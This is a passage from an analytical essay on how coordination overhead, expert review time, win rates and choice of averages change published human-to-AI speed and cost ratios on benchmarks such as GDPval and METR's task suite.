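Freelancers supplied the project briefs for the Remote Labor Index after finishing the work, when they knew what the client had wanted. Mazeika and colleagues asked them for clarifications or missing files where necessary, and rewrote every brief under the same three headings. They also instructed the AI agents not to ask questions. Other people had done much of the work of clarifying each project before an agent saw it. A freelancer's reported hours may or may not include time spent on the original emails with the client.

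### Adding the same hour to both sides

Let H be the human time for a task, M the AI system's time, and K the overhead that the task needs whoever does it. The speed ratio is then

(H + K) / (M + K)

In GDPval, the human time H is 404 minutes and the AI time M is about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, so the ratio without overhead is about 90. If we assume that the overhead K adds 60 minutes to both, the ratio falls to 464 / 64.5, or about 7. The AI system still saves about 399.5 minutes. The ratio falls because the extra hour is 13% of the total when a person does the task and 93% when the AI system does.

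The cost ratio falls in the same way. An hour of overhead costs about $54 at the experts' average pay, and including it lowers GPT-5's cost ratio from 474 to about 8. If the hour is a meeting of four people on similar pay, it costs about $214, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

The effect of leaving out overhead depends on who still has to do it.

| Who needs the extra 60 minutes | Calculation | Speed ratio |
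|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 404 / 4.5 | 90 |
| Only the human route | 464 / 4.5 | 103 |
| Both routes | 464 / 64.5 | 7.2 |
| Only the AI route | 404 / 64.5 | 6.3 |

Leaving out the overhead slightly understates the AI system's advantage if only the human route needs it, but greatly exaggerates the advantage if both routes do. The second error is much larger because M is so small. When the human route needs an extra 60 minutes, the published ratio is too low only if the AI route needs less than an extra 40 seconds. A ratio as large as 90 is therefore too high unless the AI system removes nearly all the overhead.

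The bottom row also applies if GDPval's experts already included an hour of shared overhead in their 404 minutes. The human total would stay at 404 minutes, and only the AI total would need correcting.

Once the overhead K makes up most of the total on the AI side, a faster model raises the ratio only slightly. Halving GPT-5's running time would raise the ratio from 7.2 to 7.5, while halving K would raise it to 12.6.

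### How large the overhead might be

Surveys of software engineers give some idea of a realistic K. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the previous five workdays. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging 9% and code review 5%. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, and it coincided with a push to improve security at the company.

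Other studies give different figures, partly because they define the activities differently. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) found that developers and testers spent about two hours a day in meetings, including unscheduled ones and ad hoc conversations. All roles except managers spent more time on unplanned coordination than on planned coordination, so a calendar would miss most of their coordination time. In *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021), developers spent 8–10% of their time in meetings during the pandemic, compared with 15% in an earlier study of a typical workday. *The Anatomy of a Successful Student Scrum Team* (2026) cites a 2011 study in which developers spent 45% of their time collaborating, 32% seeking information and 9% writing code.

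The studies agree more closely on how little time developers spend writing code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that both found a share of 16%, one of them covering 3,500 developers in six countries. The other 84% includes debugging and design, which are also part of the task, so it isn't all overhead.

The table shows three of these shares as minutes per GDPval task, on the assumption that the 404 minutes include no coordination and that both routes need the full amount of coordination.

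| Coordination's share of working time | K | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (Microsoft survey) | 55 minutes | 7.7 |
| 25% (two hours in an eight-hour day) | 135 minutes | 3.9 |
| 45% (2011 study) | 331 minutes | 2.2 |

An hour per task is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for software work. But GDPval covers 44 occupations, and a nurse or an estate agent may have a very different week. The calculation also spreads every meeting over the week's tasks, although some, such as company-wide announcements, are unrelated to any of them.

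If AI speeds up the core work, coordination will take up a larger share of the week even if nobody attends more meetings. Some of this may already be happening. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), professional engineers surveyed twice, six months apart, reported spending less time on most development work.

### Who still does the omitted work

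Some overhead disappears when an AI system takes over. If a designer, a programmer and a tester would otherwise pass a small web page between them, one agent that does all three jobs removes two handovers and the need to schedule work around each person's availability.

Deciding what to do is much harder to remove. Anthropic reported in 2026 that in a typical session with Claude, people make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so the human effort needed to use it depends partly on the user. Even the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is defined by the company as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, so someone still has to define the tasks.

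Working with an AI system may also involve overhead that working with a colleague wouldn't, such as writing a more detailed brief. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the brief matters by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human graders rated GPT-5's work lower with these prompts, and the model had difficulty working out the missing context.

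The deleted text had therefore been useful, but the experiment didn't measure how long somebody had spent writing it. If that took 20 minutes, and a colleague could have done the task without the text, GPT-5's speed ratio would be about 16 instead of 90.

Nobody gave the short prompts to people, so it is uncertain whether a colleague could have managed with them. In AppSci-Bench, human participants uncovered more of a simulated client's requirements than any model did, which is some evidence that people would have coped better. However, GDPval's graders judged 89% of the full prompts to be about as clear and detailed as real instructions, and less than 3% to be too detailed. If they were right, employers already write similar briefs for people, and the writing time should count on both sides of the ratio. But a brief that looks normal to a grader may still have taken several conversations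 that the grader doesn't know about.

### Checking human work and AI work

When Patwardhan and colleagues include review in their ratios, they add almost two hours of expert checking to each AI output but none to the human outputs. They acknowledge that professionals commonly check their own work on such tasks or have a supervisor do it. They also assume that the human's work is always usable, and both choices make the AI system look worse.

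There is a good case for counting review time for both human and AI work. If a law firm requires a partner to read every contract, the partner has to read drafts written by people as well as those written by AI. The Microsoft developers were already spending about 5% of their week on code review in 2024, when people still wrote most code. Kwa and colleagues include both the maintainer's time and a code reviewer's time in the cost of having a maintainer fix an issue.

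AI work may need closer checking than an expert's, which is the argument for assigning the AI side a higher cost. An expert's reported hours probably include some checking already, and a supervisor who has worked with someone for years knows which parts to skim. AI systems can also make mistakes that a professional rarely would. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. However, in 23% of the ratings, experts judged GPT-5's output to be the better one, and nobody rated the losing human outputs in the same way, so the comparison is incomplete.

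In the invented task from the start, a person takes 6 hours and an AI system takes 5 minutes, plus 90 minutes for an expert to check the AI output. Ignoring any work that has to be redone, the speed ratio is 3.8 if nobody checks the person's work, 4.1 if a supervisor checks it for 30 minutes, and 4.7 if the supervisor takes 90 minutes. Checking the person's work affects the ratio much less than whether the AI output needs checking, since the ratio is 72 when neither is checked.

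Researchers could test whether AI work is inherently slower to check than human work by giving reviewers the two separately, without saying which is which, and timing the reviews. This wouldn't capture the time a supervisor saves by trusting a particular colleague. Measuring that would require timing reviews in a real office.

### Are self-contained tasks the wrong tasks?

Some critics think the problem is more than a missing K. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that most software development depends on context that people build up over time and use to their advantage. According to the critique, METR's low-context tasks put people and AI systems on an equal footing, but in a setting unlike most programming jobs. It favors tasks that need a normal amount of context, and baseliners who already have it.

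In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes a related objection about what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work harder, such as real-time coordination, limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

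The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the messier tasks also tended to be longer. After accounting for length, Kwa and colleagues found that each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, which is still a large effect. They chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the effect may be smaller for newer models. Models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. But no task scored above 8 for messiness, so the data can't show how models would do on work as messy as a research paper.

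METR acknowledges that its research engineering problems are smaller in scope than real ones and have clearer goals and quicker feedback. In its January 2026 note, METR says that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. It says that a three-year time horizon could mean either that an AI system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can replace one who works completely alone. METR can't tell which from its data, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth between the system and a person.

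The best argument for self-contained tasks is that they can be timed fairly. The human experts and the AI system get the same information and tools and have to reach the same result. If the experts could call a colleague, their times would depend on how quickly and how well that colleague answered, and a fair comparison would require giving the AI system an equally helpful colleague. Two studies with different colleagues could then get very different human-to-AI ratios for the same task.

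This is a good reason to time self-contained tasks, but not to apply the resulting ratio to a whole job. Researchers can also time other kinds of tasks. AppSci-Bench gave people and agents the same simulated client to question, though such a client is probably quicker and more patient than a real one. METR's developer trial measured work on projects the participants knew well, but it compared people working with and without AI, rather than comparing people to an AI system working alone.

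Researchers could also keep the self-contained task and measure the overhead separately. According to METR's note, converting time horizons into a research speedup would require data, for example from screen recordings, on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. A simple first step on the human side would be to ask experts like GDPval's for three numbers instead of one: the time before they knew what to produce, the time spent producing it, and the time between the first complete version and the client's acceptance.

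## How errors in the baseline change a published ratio

The effect of an error in human time or pay depends on how those figures enter the ratio. GDPval illustrates this because Patwardhan and colleagues published nearly all the inputs to both a naive ratio and one that includes review. Their figures for GPT-5 date from 2025 and newer models score much higher, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

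### GDPval's ratios for GPT-5

| Average per task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert does the task (H) | 404 minutes | $361 |
| Expert reviews the AI output (R) | 109 minutes | $86 |
| GPT-5 does the task (M) | 4.5 minutes | $0.76 |

The bottom row follows from the published naive ratios (H / M) of 90 for speed and 474 for cost. GPT-5's win rate (w) against the experts' work was 39%.

For the review-inclusive ratio, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert has GPT-5 try the task once, reviews the output, and does the whole task from scratch if the output loses to human work. The ratio is

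H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

For time, the ratio is 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 / 360, or 1.12. For cost, it is 361 / (0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361) = 361 / 307, or 1.18. Using GPT-5 therefore saves an average of 44 minutes and $54 per task.

An expert might keep asking for new outputs until one is good enough. Each round takes M + R, the time to generate an output and review it. If each output has a probability w of being good enough, the expert needs 1/w rounds on average. The speed ratio is therefore wH / (M + R), where H is the time the expert would take to do the task without AI.

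| Model | Win rate | Naive speed ratio | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The naive ratio ranks these models in the opposite order from the other two ratios. GPT-4o is the fastest, but an expert who relied on it would lose time because they would have to redo most of its outputs.

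The figures for repeated tries assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underrates the models, since a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and review the next output faster. But a model may keep failing at the same tasks. Suppose it succeeds 70% of the time on half the tasks and 8% of the time on the rest. It would then need an average of about 7 attempts per task, instead of the 2.6 it would need if every task had the average 39% chance of success. Most experts would give up long before the twelfth attempt at a hard task.

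### How wrong the hours can be

With one try, using the model saves time if H is greater than M + R + (1 − w)H. Subtracting (1 − w)H from both sides gives the break-even condition:

wH > M + R

Using a model saves time if the expert time saved by usable outputs, averaged over all tasks, exceeds the time spent producing and reviewing an output. For GPT-5, the time saved is 158 minutes and the time spent is 113.5 minutes. The speed gain disappears if the true human time is 291 minutes, which is 28% less than the experts reported.

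| True human time | Naive speed | Review-inclusive speed | Naive cost | Review-inclusive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 minutes (half) | 45 | 0.85 | 237 | 0.92 |
| 291 minutes | 65 | 1.00 | 341 | 1.06 |
| 404 minutes (as reported) | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 |
| 808 minutes (double) | 180 | 1.33 | 948 | 1.37 |

The naive ratios change in proportion to the human time. The review-inclusive ratios change much less, but they cross 1, so an error in the human time can change whether GPT-5 appears worth using. The review-inclusive speed ratio can't exceed 1 / (1 − w), or 1.64, however long the tasks take, because the expert still has to do 61% of them.

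An average error of 28% would be large compared with the 5–10% by which people overestimate their working weeks. But the gain would disappear if experts spent 113 of the 404 minutes (28%) working out context that the GDPval prompt already provides.

These calculations hold the review time fixed at 109 minutes. An error in the reported hours would not change the review time, because OpenAI's software measured it separately. But tasks that really are shorter probably also take less time to review, so holding it fixed would be wrong for them. If the task and review times were both halved, the speed ratio would be 1.11, almost the same as before.

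The review time could also be wrong for ordinary work. It comes from graders who were seeing each task for the first time and had to compare outputs and justify their rankings. A manager who had assigned the task would already know what it involved and might need much less time. Halving the review time raises the speed ratio to 1.32, about as much as doubling the human time. If reviewing took more than 153 minutes, the gain would disappear.

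### Why wages almost cancel

Suppose the experts cost twice the median wage. The naive cost ratio doubles from 474 to 948, but the review-inclusive ratio rises only from 1.176 to 1.178. As in the lawyer example, the higher wage raises the cost on both sides of the review-inclusive ratio, and only the $0.76 for GPT-5 stays the same. Choosing between a wage, a loaded labour cost and a billing rate can therefore change the naive ratio greatly while hardly affecting the review-inclusive one.

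This works only if the reviewer is paid about as much as the person who would do the task. If a senior colleague who earns twice as much reviews the output, the ratio falls to 0.92, and using GPT-5 costs more than it saves. If someone who earns half as much can review it reliably, the ratio rises to 1.37.

A smaller difference of this kind already affects the published figures. Doing a task takes 404 minutes and costs $361, or about $54 an hour, while reviewing one takes 109 minutes and costs $86, or about $47 an hour. Longer tasks probably come from better-paid occupations, so those occupations have more weight in the average for doing the tasks than in the average for reviewing them. If both were priced at $54 an hour, the cost ratio would fall from 1.18 to 1.13, which is close to the speed ratio.

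### What a higher win rate changes

The win rate depends on how researchers treat ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define it as how often graders rate the model's work better than the expert's. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins or ties and 35.5% for clear wins, so the paper's 39% seems to include ties. Using 35.5% instead, the speed ratio would be 1.08 and the break-even time 320 minutes. Including ties makes sense here because an expert has no reason to redo work as good as their own. It helps to check whether a score from another source includes ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, shows the win rate without ties by default and wins plus ties as an option.

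Accepting only wins and ties may still be too strict, because the most common rating for GPT-5's losing outputs was "acceptable but subpar". If an employer redid only the roughly 29% of losing outputs that experts rated "bad" or "catastrophic", the share of tasks to redo would fall from 61% to about 18%, and the speed ratio would rise to about 2.2. Doubling the human time would change the ratio less. However, the formula leaves out the damage from a catastrophic error that the reviewer misses.

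Newer models win much more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, won or tied 84.9% of comparisons. The table combines OpenAI's scores with GDPval's review time. The running time for GPT-5.2 is an upper limit based on OpenAI's statement that it was more than 11 times as fast as experts, and GPT-5.5 is assumed to take the same time.

| Model | Wins or ties | Running time | Break-even human time | Ratio at 202 minutes | Ratio at 404 minutes | Ratio at 808 minutes |
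|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 minutes | 291 minutes | 0.85 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 37 minutes | 206 minutes | 0.99 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 37 minutes (assumed) | 172 minutes | 1.15 | 1.95 | 3.02 |

For GPT-5.5, halving the human time no longer removes the gain, so it is much safer to conclude that the model saves time. But the size of the gain depends more on the human time. A 10% error in the hours changes GPT-5's ratio by about 3% and GPT-5.5's by about 7%. If a model's work never needed to be redone, the ratio would be H / (M + R), which, like the naive ratio, is proportional to the human time. Accurate human baselines therefore matter more for measuring the gain as models improve.

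The formula also counts the model's running time as time the expert loses. This hardly matters when the model takes 4.5 minutes, but few experts would sit and watch for 37 minutes. If they did other work while the model ran, GPT-5.5's ratio would be about 2.4 instead of 1.95.

The calculation can't always be extended to the latest models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in October. Some published win rates also can't be used as w because they compare a model with another model instead of with human experts. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an implied win rate of about 70% against GPT-5.2 on GDPval tasks.

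### Which average to use

The median gold task takes 5 hours, 9 minutes more than GPT-5's break-even time. At 5 hours, the naive speed ratio is 67 and the review-inclusive ratio is 1.01. At the mean of 9.49 hours, from the same table of task characteristics, the ratios are 127 and 1.24. If every task had the same review time and win rate, nearly half the gold tasks would take longer with GPT-5 than without it.

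The mean suits an employer who needs all the tasks done, but the median is more informative for someone deciding about one ordinary task. The mean is also less certain because a few very long tasks affect it so much. The times in that table have a standard deviation of 13.75 hours. If the 220 tasks were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about 7.7 to 11.3 hours, or 19% either way. The same 19% uncertainty around the 404 minutes would give a review-inclusive speed ratio between 1.04 and 1.18, even if every expert had reported the time correctly.

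Using one average win rate for all tasks also understates the time spent redoing work, because models won less often on longer tasks, which take longer to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 28%. The average task time and win rate are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the average time spent redoing work is 280 minutes instead of 246, and the speed ratio falls from 1.12 to 1.03. The published 1.12 is therefore probably a little too high.

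In this example, GPT-5 is still more useful for the long tasks. When review takes 109 minutes for every task, trying GPT-5 saves an average of 85 minutes on a long task and wastes 63 on a short one. An expert who used it only for the long tasks would return the ratio to 1.12.

GDPval's naive ratio divides the average human time by the average AI time, but a study could instead calculate a ratio for each task and average the ratios.

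| | Human time | AI time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 60 |
| Task B | 600 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 |
| Both tasks | 660 minutes | 61 minutes | 10.8 |

If an expert takes ten hours on one task and one hour on another, and an AI system takes 60 minutes and 1 minute, the speed ratios are 10 and 60. The average of these ratios is 35, while the ratio of the average times is 10.8. For someone who needs both tasks done, 10.8 is the relevant ratio, because the AI system does them in 61 minutes instead of 660. The average of the ratios gives the one-hour task as much weight as the ten-hour one. It also depends on which time is divided by which. Averaging AI time divided by human time gives 0.058, which corresponds to a speed ratio of 17. The geometric mean of the speed ratios, 24.5, is the same in both directions, but it doesn't show how much total time someone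 would save.

Errors in the human times affect the two averages differently. If task A takes a person twice the baseline time, the average of the ratios rises from 35 to 65, but the ratio of the averages rises only from 10.8 to 11.8. If task B takes twice its baseline time instead, the average of the ratios rises only to 40, but the ratio of the averages rises to 20.7. Accurate times therefore matter most for short tasks when a study averages ratios, and for long tasks when it divides averages.

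### What a study has to disclose

To repeat these calculations for another study, a reader needs the human time and its source, the hourly price, the AI system's time and cost, the share of its outputs that are usable, and the time needed to review its outputs. Ideally, the study would report these figures for each task. A reader could then use a different average, leave out the longest tasks, or check whether the AI system fails mostly on long ones.

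Existing reporting standards cover part of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers should report the qualifications of the people in a human baseline and the resources they could use. If they summarise the human results with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one used for the AI results, they should explain why. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. A study of speed or cost would also need to report wages and review times.

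Developers have followed such recommendations unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details and omitted a few, but they were inconsistent about many others. The sample is tiny, and the comparison covered chemical and biological tests, not working times.

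GDPval does well by these criteria. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the experts' qualifications, give their formulas and measure the review time, so the break-even time is easy to calculate. The paper's main weakness is that its tables summarise the hours instead of listing them by task. OpenAI has released the prompts and reference files for the 220 gold tasks. If it also released each task's reported hours, review time and win rate, anyone could replace the rough calculation based on averages with an exact one.

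OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the 2026 office benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, also meets several of the criteria. It reports how long people took, which tools they could use and how the researchers combined the times. But its average scores don't show how many of the AI-produced files were usable, because a set with a few perfect files can have the same average as a set of mediocre ones.

The break-even condition still gives an answer for one model, MiniMax M3, which took 2.28 hours per task compared with 2.32 for people. Even if all its files were usable, someone who waited for the model would save time only if reviewing a file took less than about two and a half minutes. Someone who did other work while it ran could save a lot of time.

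According to AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet*, tasks in OpenAI's internal benchmark Expert-SWE have a median estimated human time of 20 hours, and GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. These figures don't give a speed ratio, because they don't include the model's running time. But if the model succeeds on 73.1% of 20-hour tasks, trying it saves time on average as long as running it and checking the result take less than 14.6 hours. If the tasks really take 5 hours, a quarter of the estimate, the limit is still about 3.7 hours. So GPT-5.5 probably saves time on such tasks even if the estimated hours are badly wrong, provided that passing solutions need little further work.
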